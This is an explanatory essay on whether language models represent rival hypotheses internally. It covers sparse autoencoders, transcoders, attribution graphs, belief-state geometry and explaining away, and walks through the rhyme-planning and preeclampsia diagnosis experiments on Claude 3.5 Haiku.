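# Do language models hold several candidate explanations at once? Evidence from sparse features in diagnosis and ambiguity

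## Abduction, differential diagnosis and the tools for reading a model's activations

A sixty-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. A heart attack would explain both symptoms, and so would a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in an artery of the lung. The doctor keeps both on a list, along with a few less likely conditions, and looks for evidence that would distinguish them, such as a heart tracing, a scan, or a swollen calf where the clot could have formed. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis, and they narrow it as results come in.

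The doctor's reasoning is an example of what philosophers call abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can also answer the doctor's question, often correctly, but it is much harder to find out how they reach the answer. A model might build up a list of diseases like hers and pick from it, or it might go straight from the symptoms to one disease without ever representing an alternative. The written answer could be the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers need to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The tools used below for doing that date mostly from 2023 or later.

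### Generating candidates and selecting one

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its usual form. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be unsurprising, so there is reason to suspect A. This inference is not deductively valid and supports only a suspicion. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: everything that was in the bag is white, these balls are white, therefore these balls were in the bag. The conclusion could be false because white balls also come from other places. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, but doctors could hardly begin a diagnosis without reasoning this way.

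Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, that Peirce described abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Most scholars now read him as concerned mainly with forming hypotheses. In 1965, Gilbert Harman shifted the emphasis to choosing, under the name "inference to the best explanation". On his account, we accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any competitor would, so comparison is part of the definition. Peter Lipton later combined forming and choosing into one process, in which we first generate a limited set of plausible competitors and then select the best of them.

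Salimi and colleagues adopt Lipton's scheme for language models. Generation takes an observation and produces a set of candidate hypotheses, h₁ to hₙ. Selection evaluates them by standards such as simplicity, fit with background knowledge and predictive power, and returns the best one, h*. Recalling a familiar pattern counts as generation even if it isn't creative, and it is all that the case of the man with chest pain requires.

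The distinction shows up in test scores. Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on two versions of DDXPlus, a benchmark of patient cases. When the prompt listed the candidate diseases, the strongest model, GPT-5.4, ranked the right one first in 79.75% of cases and in its top three in 98.7%. When it had to name the diseases itself, the right one was in its top three in only 63.0%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because in the open version another model judged strictly whether two disease names matched. Both scores also measure only outputs, so we can't tell from them whether a model that ranked the right disease first ever represented the second one.

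### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a position from earlier positions in the text. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a simple neural network, transforms what it finds at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as two steps, here in lighter notation:

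x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Later layers can use what an early layer has computed about the patient, whether one candidate disease or three, only through the residual stream, either at the same position or through attention to another one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then into probabilities.

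Looking for a "pulmonary embolism" signal in the MLP's individual units, its neurons, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from seeing that such a neuron, called polysemantic, is active.

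One likely cause is superposition. The residual stream of the small open model Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so it has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can make use of many more concepts than that. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a network can get around this limit by assigning concepts to directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as few of the concepts are active at the same time.

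Training for next-token prediction can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore gave up on designing models with readable neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models.

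The pieces they decompose activations into are features. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a direction or unit that a sparse dictionary method finds, that is active on few inputs, and that often matches a concept a person can recognize. The best-known such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of active features. It takes an activation vector x and computes

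f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b_d from x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_e, adds a second offset b_e, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives f, a list of feature activations that is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The second line, the decoder, adds up these directions, weighted by the activations in f, to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

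Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations in f. Without the penalty, the network could reconstruct x by activating thousands of units at once, none of which would have a specific meaning. The penalty increases with every activation, so training favors describing x with a few features that fit it well. The columns of W_d have a fixed length because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

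The penalty also affects what the features represent. The same researchers found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics. They suspect that the model may partly split the word by context in this way, but acknowledge that the penalty may exaggerate it, since one feature for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than two active features for "the" and "physics". In principle, the same could happen in diagnosis, where a single feature for "chest pain of unclear cause" would incur a smaller penalty than separate features for heart attack and embolism, regardless of how the model represents them. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

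Features come without labels, so researchers give each one a short description, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write these labels, then tested each one by asking the model to predict from the label alone where the feature would be active in new text. For the first five features in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The ways in which labels fail matter when someone wants to call a feature a hypothesis. Researchers can also check a label by removing the feature and measuring how the model's output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature active on apostrophes from the residual stream, the logit for "s" fell most, as expected if the feature helps the model write "let's".

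### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE identifies the features present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. Suppose one SAE finds a "chest pain" feature before an MLP and another finds a "heart attack" feature after it. The link between them passes through the MLP's many nonlinear neurons, so a link measured on one prompt may not hold on the next.

A transcoder removes this obstacle with a change to the training target. Its equations have the same shape as an SAE's. But where the SAE receives x and learns to reproduce x, the transcoder receives the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, again with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. It is a sparse stand-in for a computation. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one, at the same position and leaving attention aside, then comes down to a product of two numbers:

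(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it holds information about the model's general behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to find the vocabulary items that feed most directly into one feature in GPT-2 small. The top items were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they could identify it as a feature for Polish surnames without reading any example texts. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

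*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which generalizes SAEs and transcoders by reading from and writing to several layers at once. A single crosscoder feature can therefore represent a concept that separate SAEs would represent with a near-identical feature at every layer.

### Building and checking an attribution graph

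Researchers can use transcoders to try to trace the whole process by which a model gets from prompt to answer. They show this as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the method. One of its examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer research model continues with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

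The work starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Swapping these features in for the model's own MLPs gives a replacement model. On its own the replacement is a rough copy. The largest version for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and those it found very easy.)

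Half is not good enough to explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues patch the copy for the one prompt under study. At every layer and position, they measure the gap between the true MLP output and the copy's imitation of it, and add that gap back in. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node influences later nodes, but it has no inputs and no interpretable meaning, so the explanation stops there. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalize the vectors at their values from the original model's run. The patched copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the patching guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

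Once the attention patterns are fixed, the remaining influence of one feature on another is linear. Each edge in the graph is the source feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead into it. If a "chest pain" feature had activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "heart attack" feature, its edge would contribute 1. Edges can also be negative. In the basketball example, features for "sport" raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports, while features linked to Michael Jordan promote basketball-related features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the one for football. This somewhat resembles choosing among a set of candidates, but the candidates here are next words rather than explanations, and recalling a fact about a famous athlete is not abduction.

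The drawback is that the graph leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but unhelpful, because the interesting step, finding the right place to look, happened in the attention pattern.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output logits, counted over all paths. At the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can therefore miss rival hypotheses. Pruning tends to remove a disease feature that was active but had little effect on the answer. A disease feature that other features had suppressed to zero would be missing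 even from the raw graph, which by default includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph omits inactive features and suggest comparing pairs of prompts, since a feature missing on one prompt may appear on the other.

The remaining features still include many near-duplicates. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only their connection to the letter D matters for working out the group's acronym. Researchers therefore group features with related meanings by hand into a supernode, which they treat as one node. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. A supernode called "heart attack" would depend on how people labeled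 its features and on their decision to group them.

All of this describes the copy, so researchers check it on the original model by raising, lowering or zeroing a feature's activation during a run and seeing what changes. In the basketball example, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the basketball logit and a much smaller one on the other supernode, as expected if the two paths run side by side. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. They warn against reading too much into this, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when the same pattern would have given 92.

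Across many pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. This is good evidence for individual links but weaker evidence for long chains. One layer after a disturbance, the patched copy and the original still responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. The interventions are also coarse. Researchers usually change a whole supernode at once, often pushing it to the negative of its normal value, and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. They keep attention patterns fixed during these interventions too, so an effect that works by redirecting attention would not show up.

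### The state of research on abduction inside models

Researchers have so far made little use of these tools to study abduction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in several settings, including a medical diagnosis. The survey by Salimi and colleagues covers more than 60 papers on abduction in language models, up to February 2026. Nearly all of them study what models write: which explanation they choose, how good their own explanations are, and how training or prompting changes their scores. Most of what the survey counts as progress on interpretability also concerns written output, such as reasoning traces that a person can inspect step by step.

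The survey describes how models carry out abduction internally as "largely unexplored". Its open questions include which attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) are active while a model generates hypotheses, which are active while it evaluates them, and how a model represents and compares competing candidates. Salimi and colleagues propose looking for the components involved, then damping or amplifying them to see whether the model's choice of explanation changes.

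## What would show that a model holds several hypotheses and selects one

Several quite different mechanisms could make a model choose a different explanation when a component is damped, including one in which the candidate explanations never affect each other. It is therefore worth deciding beforehand what evidence would show that the model holds several hypotheses and selects one.

Take the man with chest pain again, and suppose researchers have found one feature that they label "heart attack" and another that they label "pulmonary embolism". Five tests bear on whether the model treats these as rival hypotheses and chooses between them:

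1. Co-activation: both features are active on the same prompt, at the same position.
2. Evidence: each feature responds to the findings that bear on it. A swollen calf in the prompt should raise the embolism feature more than the heart attack feature.
3. Influence: raising or lowering either feature changes what the model writes.
4. Rivalry: when one disease is certain, the other feature weakens, because the symptoms no longer need a second explanation.
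5. Settlement: researchers can find where in the model one candidate wins, and by what mechanism.

Co-activation is easy to observe, but it doesn't establish that the model holds both diseases as hypotheses. Medical texts about chest pain often mention both diseases, so both features might be active only because the topic is chest pain. The evidence test helps because a feature that only tracks the topic should stay about as active when the prompt also includes a normal heart tracing or a swollen calf.

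The influence test is necessary because activations can contain information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small model trained to read information from the activations, could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but that would not show that the model had planned them. In diagnosis, the test should also cover the losing candidate. If lowering the embolism feature changes nothing, the model may have represented the disease, but not as a candidate answer.

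### Explaining away

The rivalry test comes from probability theory. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, illustrate it with an invented illness, Ling fever, which three kinds of mosquito carry. A positive test for the fever makes it more likely that each kind has bitten the patient. If it then turns out that one kind did, bites from the other two become less likely again, because the fever already has an explanation. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and evidence E, explaining away means that

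P(H2 | E, H1) < P(H2 | E)

where the vertical bar stands for "given".

The standard model of such cases, the noisy-or, assumes that the causes occur independently and that each one produces the effect with a fixed probability v, whatever the others do. With two causes present, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)

where λ covers any causes outside the model. Suppose that two diseases each have a prior probability of 10%, that each produces a certain symptom 80% of the time, and that nothing else produces it. Once the symptom appears, each disease has a probability of about 53%. If a scan confirms one of them, the other falls to about 12%. If the scan instead rules one out, the other rises to 100%, since nothing else could have caused the symptom. Cruz and colleagues call this opposite effect augmentation.

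Explaining away is the right inference for only some pairs of causes. If two kinds of mosquito rarely bite but nearly always bite together, learning that one has bitten makes it more likely that the other has too. The same could be true of diseases that tend to occur together, so researchers need to choose a pair for which explaining away is correct. Cruz and colleagues note that people also show the effect less strongly than the theory predicts, so a weak effect in a language model would not by itself distinguish it from human reasoners.

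The noisy-or also predicts that when the symptom is definitely absent, confirming one cause leaves the probability of the other unchanged. As a control, researchers could describe a patient with a confirmed embolism and no symptoms. If the heart attack feature drops as far for this patient as for the man with chest pain, the drop has nothing to do with explaining the pain.

Confirming the embolism in the prompt and raising the embolism feature by hand are different experiments. New text changes many features at once, so it shows how the model responds to a confirmed diagnosis but not which features cause the response. Raising the feature by hand isolates its effect but may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. In both experiments, the inequality is between probabilities, and a feature's activation may not measure the model's confidence.

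### Features, belief states and next-token probabilities

So far each hypothesis has had its own feature. A model could instead store the whole set of probabilities as one point in a subspace of its activations. With three candidate diseases, each way of dividing the probability among them is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one disease, and the centre represents an even split. The model might then have no single direction that represents "embolism" on its own.

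Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found such points in small transformers. They trained the models on tokens from hidden Markov models, which are sources that move among hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer cannot see the state, but can keep a probability for each one. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. When a token x arrives, the observer updates it to

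η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1. A doctor updating a differential diagnosis does much the same, with the disease as the hidden state and the findings as tokens, except that the disease usually doesn't change.

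One of their examples shows why a belief state is more than a distribution over next tokens. A source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, and the observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. If she sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If she sees 0 and then 1, she can be certain that the random digit comes next, and it is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. An even distribution over next tokens can therefore reflect two possible hypotheses, or a single hypothesis under which the outcome is random.

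Output probabilities are also ambiguous evidence in diagnosis. A model might give similar probabilities to "heart attack" and "pulmonary embolism" because it represents both diseases as possible explanations, or because both terms often follow descriptions of chest pain. It might also split probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are two names for one hypothesis.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep distinctions that they do not need for predicting the next token. They used a source with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states. The distances between the recovered points closely matched the distances theory predicts, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The belief states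 appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, not in the last layer alone, so a search confined to the last layer could miss alternatives that the model had represented earlier.

Those models were tiny and had trained on nothing else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in six ordinary open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random belief states failed. The models' predictions also depended on this information. They stayed about as good when the researchers wrote an appropriate belief state into the subspace representing belief states, and became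 much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one.

This is the best evidence that a large language model can keep a probability distribution over hidden alternatives, but the alternatives are states of a letter-generating machine. The models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions levelled off, far more text than a case description contains. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, with a hidden variable that switches among eight states. A linear readout recovered the student model's belief state, which was a noisier version of the ideal observer's. One control model scored poorly on the full belief state, but the readout still guessed the current state more often than chance. Being able to read off the leading candidate therefore doesn't prove that the model keeps probabilities for the rest.

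Without a planted variable, nobody knows the right belief state in advance, so researchers have to search for triangles among a model's features. A triangle they find may be what Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, calls a tiling artifact, where several SAE features each cover one region of the triangle without the model combining them into a mixture. To check for this, Levinson tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. In Gemma-2-9B, five of 13 promising groups of features passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The groups that passed concerned things like grammatical person and the roles of words in a sentence, not competing explanations. Steering gave weaker support, because the scores for random groups overlapped with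 those for most of the real ones.

The subspace may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a toy task in which a model's beliefs about the parameters of a distribution lie on smooth, curved surfaces. Pushing the activations in a straight line from one belief toward another could then move them to a point that corresponds to neither.

There is also some evidence that models retain alternatives they never write down. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes for different parts of the computation shared. They found that models preserve information about correct continuations other than the one they produce, though how much depends on the task and the quality of the model. The measure is an average over many inputs, so it cannot show that two candidates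 were present on any one prompt. Without an intervention, it also cannot show whether the model used the information.

### Three ways for one candidate to win

If a model does represent both diseases, the most literal form of competition would be inhibition, in which activity in one hypothesis directly lowers activity in the other. Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, built a theory of reasoning around this idea and implemented it in a program called ECHO, which he applied to cases such as Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against phlogiston. Each proposition in ECHO is a unit in a network. A hypothesis has excitatory links to the evidence it explains and inhibitory links to propositions that contradict it.

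*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out in full a later version of the theory, which extends inhibition to hypotheses that compete without contradicting each other. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but scientists usually treat them as rival explanations, so ECHO puts an inhibitory link between them. Thagard acknowledges that some effects have several causes and that a patient can have more than one disease. The theory therefore treats two hypotheses as competitors by default, unless there is reason to think they belong together.

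ECHO reaches a decision by updating all its units repeatedly. If a is a unit's activation and n is its net input (the sum of its neighbours' activations times the link weights), the new activation is

a(1 − d) + n(1 − a) when n is positive

a(1 − d) + n(a + 1) otherwise

where d is a decay rate. Activations stay between −1, for complete rejection, and 1, for complete acceptance. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for decay. Take a simplified case in which heart attack explains two findings, embolism explains one, and the findings stay fully active. The network settles with heart attack at about 0.60 and embolism at about 0.07. If we remove the heart attack unit, embolism climbs to 0.44. It had been low mainly because of its rival.

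A transformer cannot copy this arrangement exactly. Links in ECHO run in both directions, and the updates continue until the activations settle, which takes dozens of rounds in the example above. At any one position in a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, through a fixed number of layers. A feature can suppress another in a later layer, but not one in the same layer.

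Claude 3.5 Haiku contains inhibition of this one-way kind. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, which suggests that the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism. The experiment still shows that one group of features can suppress another, but these groups control whether the model answers and don't represent rival explanations.

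Selection could also happen without any interaction between the candidates. Each disease feature would raise the logit of its own answer, and the answers would be compared only at the output, when logits are converted to probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to 1, raising one answer's logit lowers the probability of the others.

The remaining possibility is that both candidates stay active through the early layers and a later component suppresses one of them. That component might reduce the candidate's effect on the output without changing the feature that represents it. Some attention heads are known to do roughly this with names, lowering the logit of a name that has already appeared.

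Explaining away in a model's answers would not tell us which of these mechanisms produced it. Thagard discusses an example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a burglary or an earthquake could have set off a house alarm, and a radio report of an earthquake makes the burglary less likely. ECHO produces this result through an inhibitory link between the two hypotheses. Pearl's probabilistic network has no such link, only links from each cause to the alarm, and the probability of burglary falls as a result of the calculation.

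### Why a changed answer does not prove competition

An intervention can easily mislead, as a small calculation shows. Suppose feature P has an activation of 3.0 and feature B an activation of 1.2, and each adds its activation to the logit of a different answer. A third answer has a logit of 0.5 from other sources. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The exponentials are 20.1, 3.3 and 1.6, so the probabilities are about 80%, 13% and 7%.

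If P is set to zero, the logit of its answer becomes 0. The exponentials of the three logits are then 1, 3.3 and 1.6, which give probabilities of about 17%, 56% and 28%. B's answer, previously the runner-up, is now the most likely, although P and B never interacted and B is still at 1.2. An observer who saw only the answers might well conclude that P had been inhibiting B. The switch that Lindsey and colleagues observed when they suppressed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, is consistent with inhibition or with no interaction.

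In a model where P does inhibit B, the evidence for B might give it an activation of 2.4, which P lowers by 0.4 for each unit of its own activation, or 1.2 in all. B again ends up at 1.2, and the starting probabilities are the same as before. But when P goes to zero, B rises to 2.4.

| | Both features active | P set to zero, no interaction | P set to zero, after inhibiting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's answer | 80% | 17% | 7% |
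| B's answer | 13% | 56% | 81% |
| Third answer | 7% | 28% | 12% |

B's answer wins in both versions, so the decisive measurement is whether B itself rises. If P has no effect on the third answer, comparing B's answer with the third also helps tell the versions apart. Without interaction, B's answer stays twice as likely as the third after the intervention, but with inhibition it becomes almost seven times as likely.

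Suppression could happen late, with B's activation staying at 2.4 while a later component halves B's contribution to the output. Removing P would then leave B's activation unchanged but increase B's effect on the answer. To detect this, researchers have to track B's contribution through the later layers as well as its activation.

Researchers also have to choose carefully the layer at which they measure B. In their interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at preset values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the effect of one feature on another is guaranteed to match the direct effect in the attribution graph, so a rise in B there would add nothing to what the graph already showed. A rise after that layer could reveal something new about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important check. This is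 a reasonable guard against artifacts of the method, but the output alone is usually too coarse to distinguish inhibition from independent support.

### Planned rhymes as a boundary case

The clearest published example of a model holding several candidates involves poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the wording before it. When they injected features for a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

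The example passes the co-activation test and partly passes the evidence test, because the candidates depend on the sound of the first line. It also passes the influence test, most clearly for "rabbit". It is inconclusive on rivalry, since the calculation above shows that two features that never interact would produce the same switch to "habit". Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some features or because the model does not always plan.

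"Rabbit" and "habit" are also candidate outputs, not explanations. The model needs a word that rhymes and makes sense, not a cause that would make the first line less surprising. The case shows that a model can have two possible answers active well before it writes one. This makes it more plausible that a model does the same with diagnoses, but it isn't evidence that it does.

Work on other models suggests that this kind of planning depends on model size. Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition, a model shows latent planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later word and to write a context that suits that word. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably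 wrote "an" when it was correct, doing so on more than 80% of those examples. The two smallest models always chose "a".

The mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, often chose the wrong article even though they had features for the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features by five on the "an" examples that the models had failed, performance improved drastically, while boosting random features did not help. A model can evidently represent the right candidate too weakly for it to determine the answer. Someone who checked only whether the feature was present would have credited these models with a plan that they mostly failed to carry out.

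The results for rhyming couplets were more mixed. Strengthening the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models use that rhyme, with at most about 40% accuracy, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did, so the models had selected a sound early without shaping the line around it.

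Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a conclusion more favorable to planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations on lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They also took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and asked for a new ending. The intended rhyme came back more often than chance in every model, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to it.

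Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Hanna and Ameisen picked out rhyme features with an automatic rule that they say misses many. Maar and colleagues used an average difference in activations, which includes whatever separates the two rhymes, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it. Their intervention is therefore more sensitive, but it combines everything into one vector and cannot show whether the model represented several separate words at once. Both experiments also steer a model toward one chosen rhyme at a time, so they provide good evidence of influence but little evidence about how two candidates that are active together affect each other.

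## Candidate diagnoses in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the candidate rhymes, also looked for candidate diagnoses. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku four short medical cases, each ending with a request for the one further symptom most worth asking about. They built an attribution graph for each answer, and in one case they also suppressed some of the graph's features to see whether the answer would change.

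### A pregnant woman with abdominal pain

The main case concerns a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high (162/98), and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt ends mid-sentence, just before naming the symptom to ask her about. The model's most likely continuation is "visual disturbances", and its second most likely is "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

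Both answers point to preeclampsia. *Preeclampsia*, an entry in the online medical reference StatPearls, describes the disorder as new high blood pressure in pregnancy, usually with protein in the urine and mostly after the 20th week. Merck Manuals' *Preeclampsia and Eclampsia* lists visual disturbances, severe headache, nausea and pain in the upper right abdomen among the signs of severe disease.

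The woman's pain and liver results could also come from her biliary system, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Her gallbladder might be inflamed (cholecystitis), or her bile might not be flowing properly (cholestasis). The case therefore has a leading diagnosis and at least one reasonable alternative, neither of which appears in the prompt.

A model could give the right answer here without representing any disease. Medical texts often list visual disturbances next to headache, high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, so a model that had learned only which terms occur together might complete the list. In that case, the graph should show the findings directly influencing the answer.

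Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the woman's findings activate a group of features for preeclampsia, which activate features for other signs of the disease: visual deficits, swelling, bleeding, protein in the urine and pain in the upper middle abdomen. The features for visual deficits and protein in the urine contribute to the model's two most likely answers. Features for biliary disorders such as cholecystitis and cholestasis are active at the same time.

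Pregnancy is by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The pain, the headache and the liver results add less. A doctor would probably weight these findings in a similar order, since preeclampsia is by definition a disorder of blood pressure in pregnancy, and headaches and abdominal pain have many causes.

The second answer is slightly odd because the question was about something the woman might be experiencing, and patients don't normally notice protein in their urine. The preeclampsia features may promote anything associated with the disease, whether or not it fits the question.

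The group that the researchers label "preeclampsia" includes features that are most active on the word itself, others that are most active on discussions of the symptoms, and others that are most active on any text about the condition. A feature for passages that list preeclampsia symptoms could be active here just because the prompt lists some of them. The features tied to the word are better evidence of an inferred diagnosis, because the word never appears in the prompt.

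### Suppressing the preeclampsia features

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set the preeclampsia features to −2 times their normal activation. The model's most likely question then became whether the woman had a decreased appetite, and its explanation included acute cholecystitis or biliary disease as a potential diagnosis. They point out that poor appetite is a common symptom of biliary disorders, the alternative they had already seen in the graph.

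Preeclampsia does not seem to have been suppressing the biliary hypothesis, because the biliary features did not become more active in response to the intervention. A figure from Lindsey and colleagues gives the activation of six other groups of features after the intervention, including the biliary group, as a percentage of their original level. Four groups were at 0%, one was at 37% and one was at 98%, so none became more active. The 98% almost certainly belongs to the biliary group. The researchers write that the intervention switched off the features for symptoms of preeclampsia, and the biliary group is the only one of the six that doesn't represent such a symptom.

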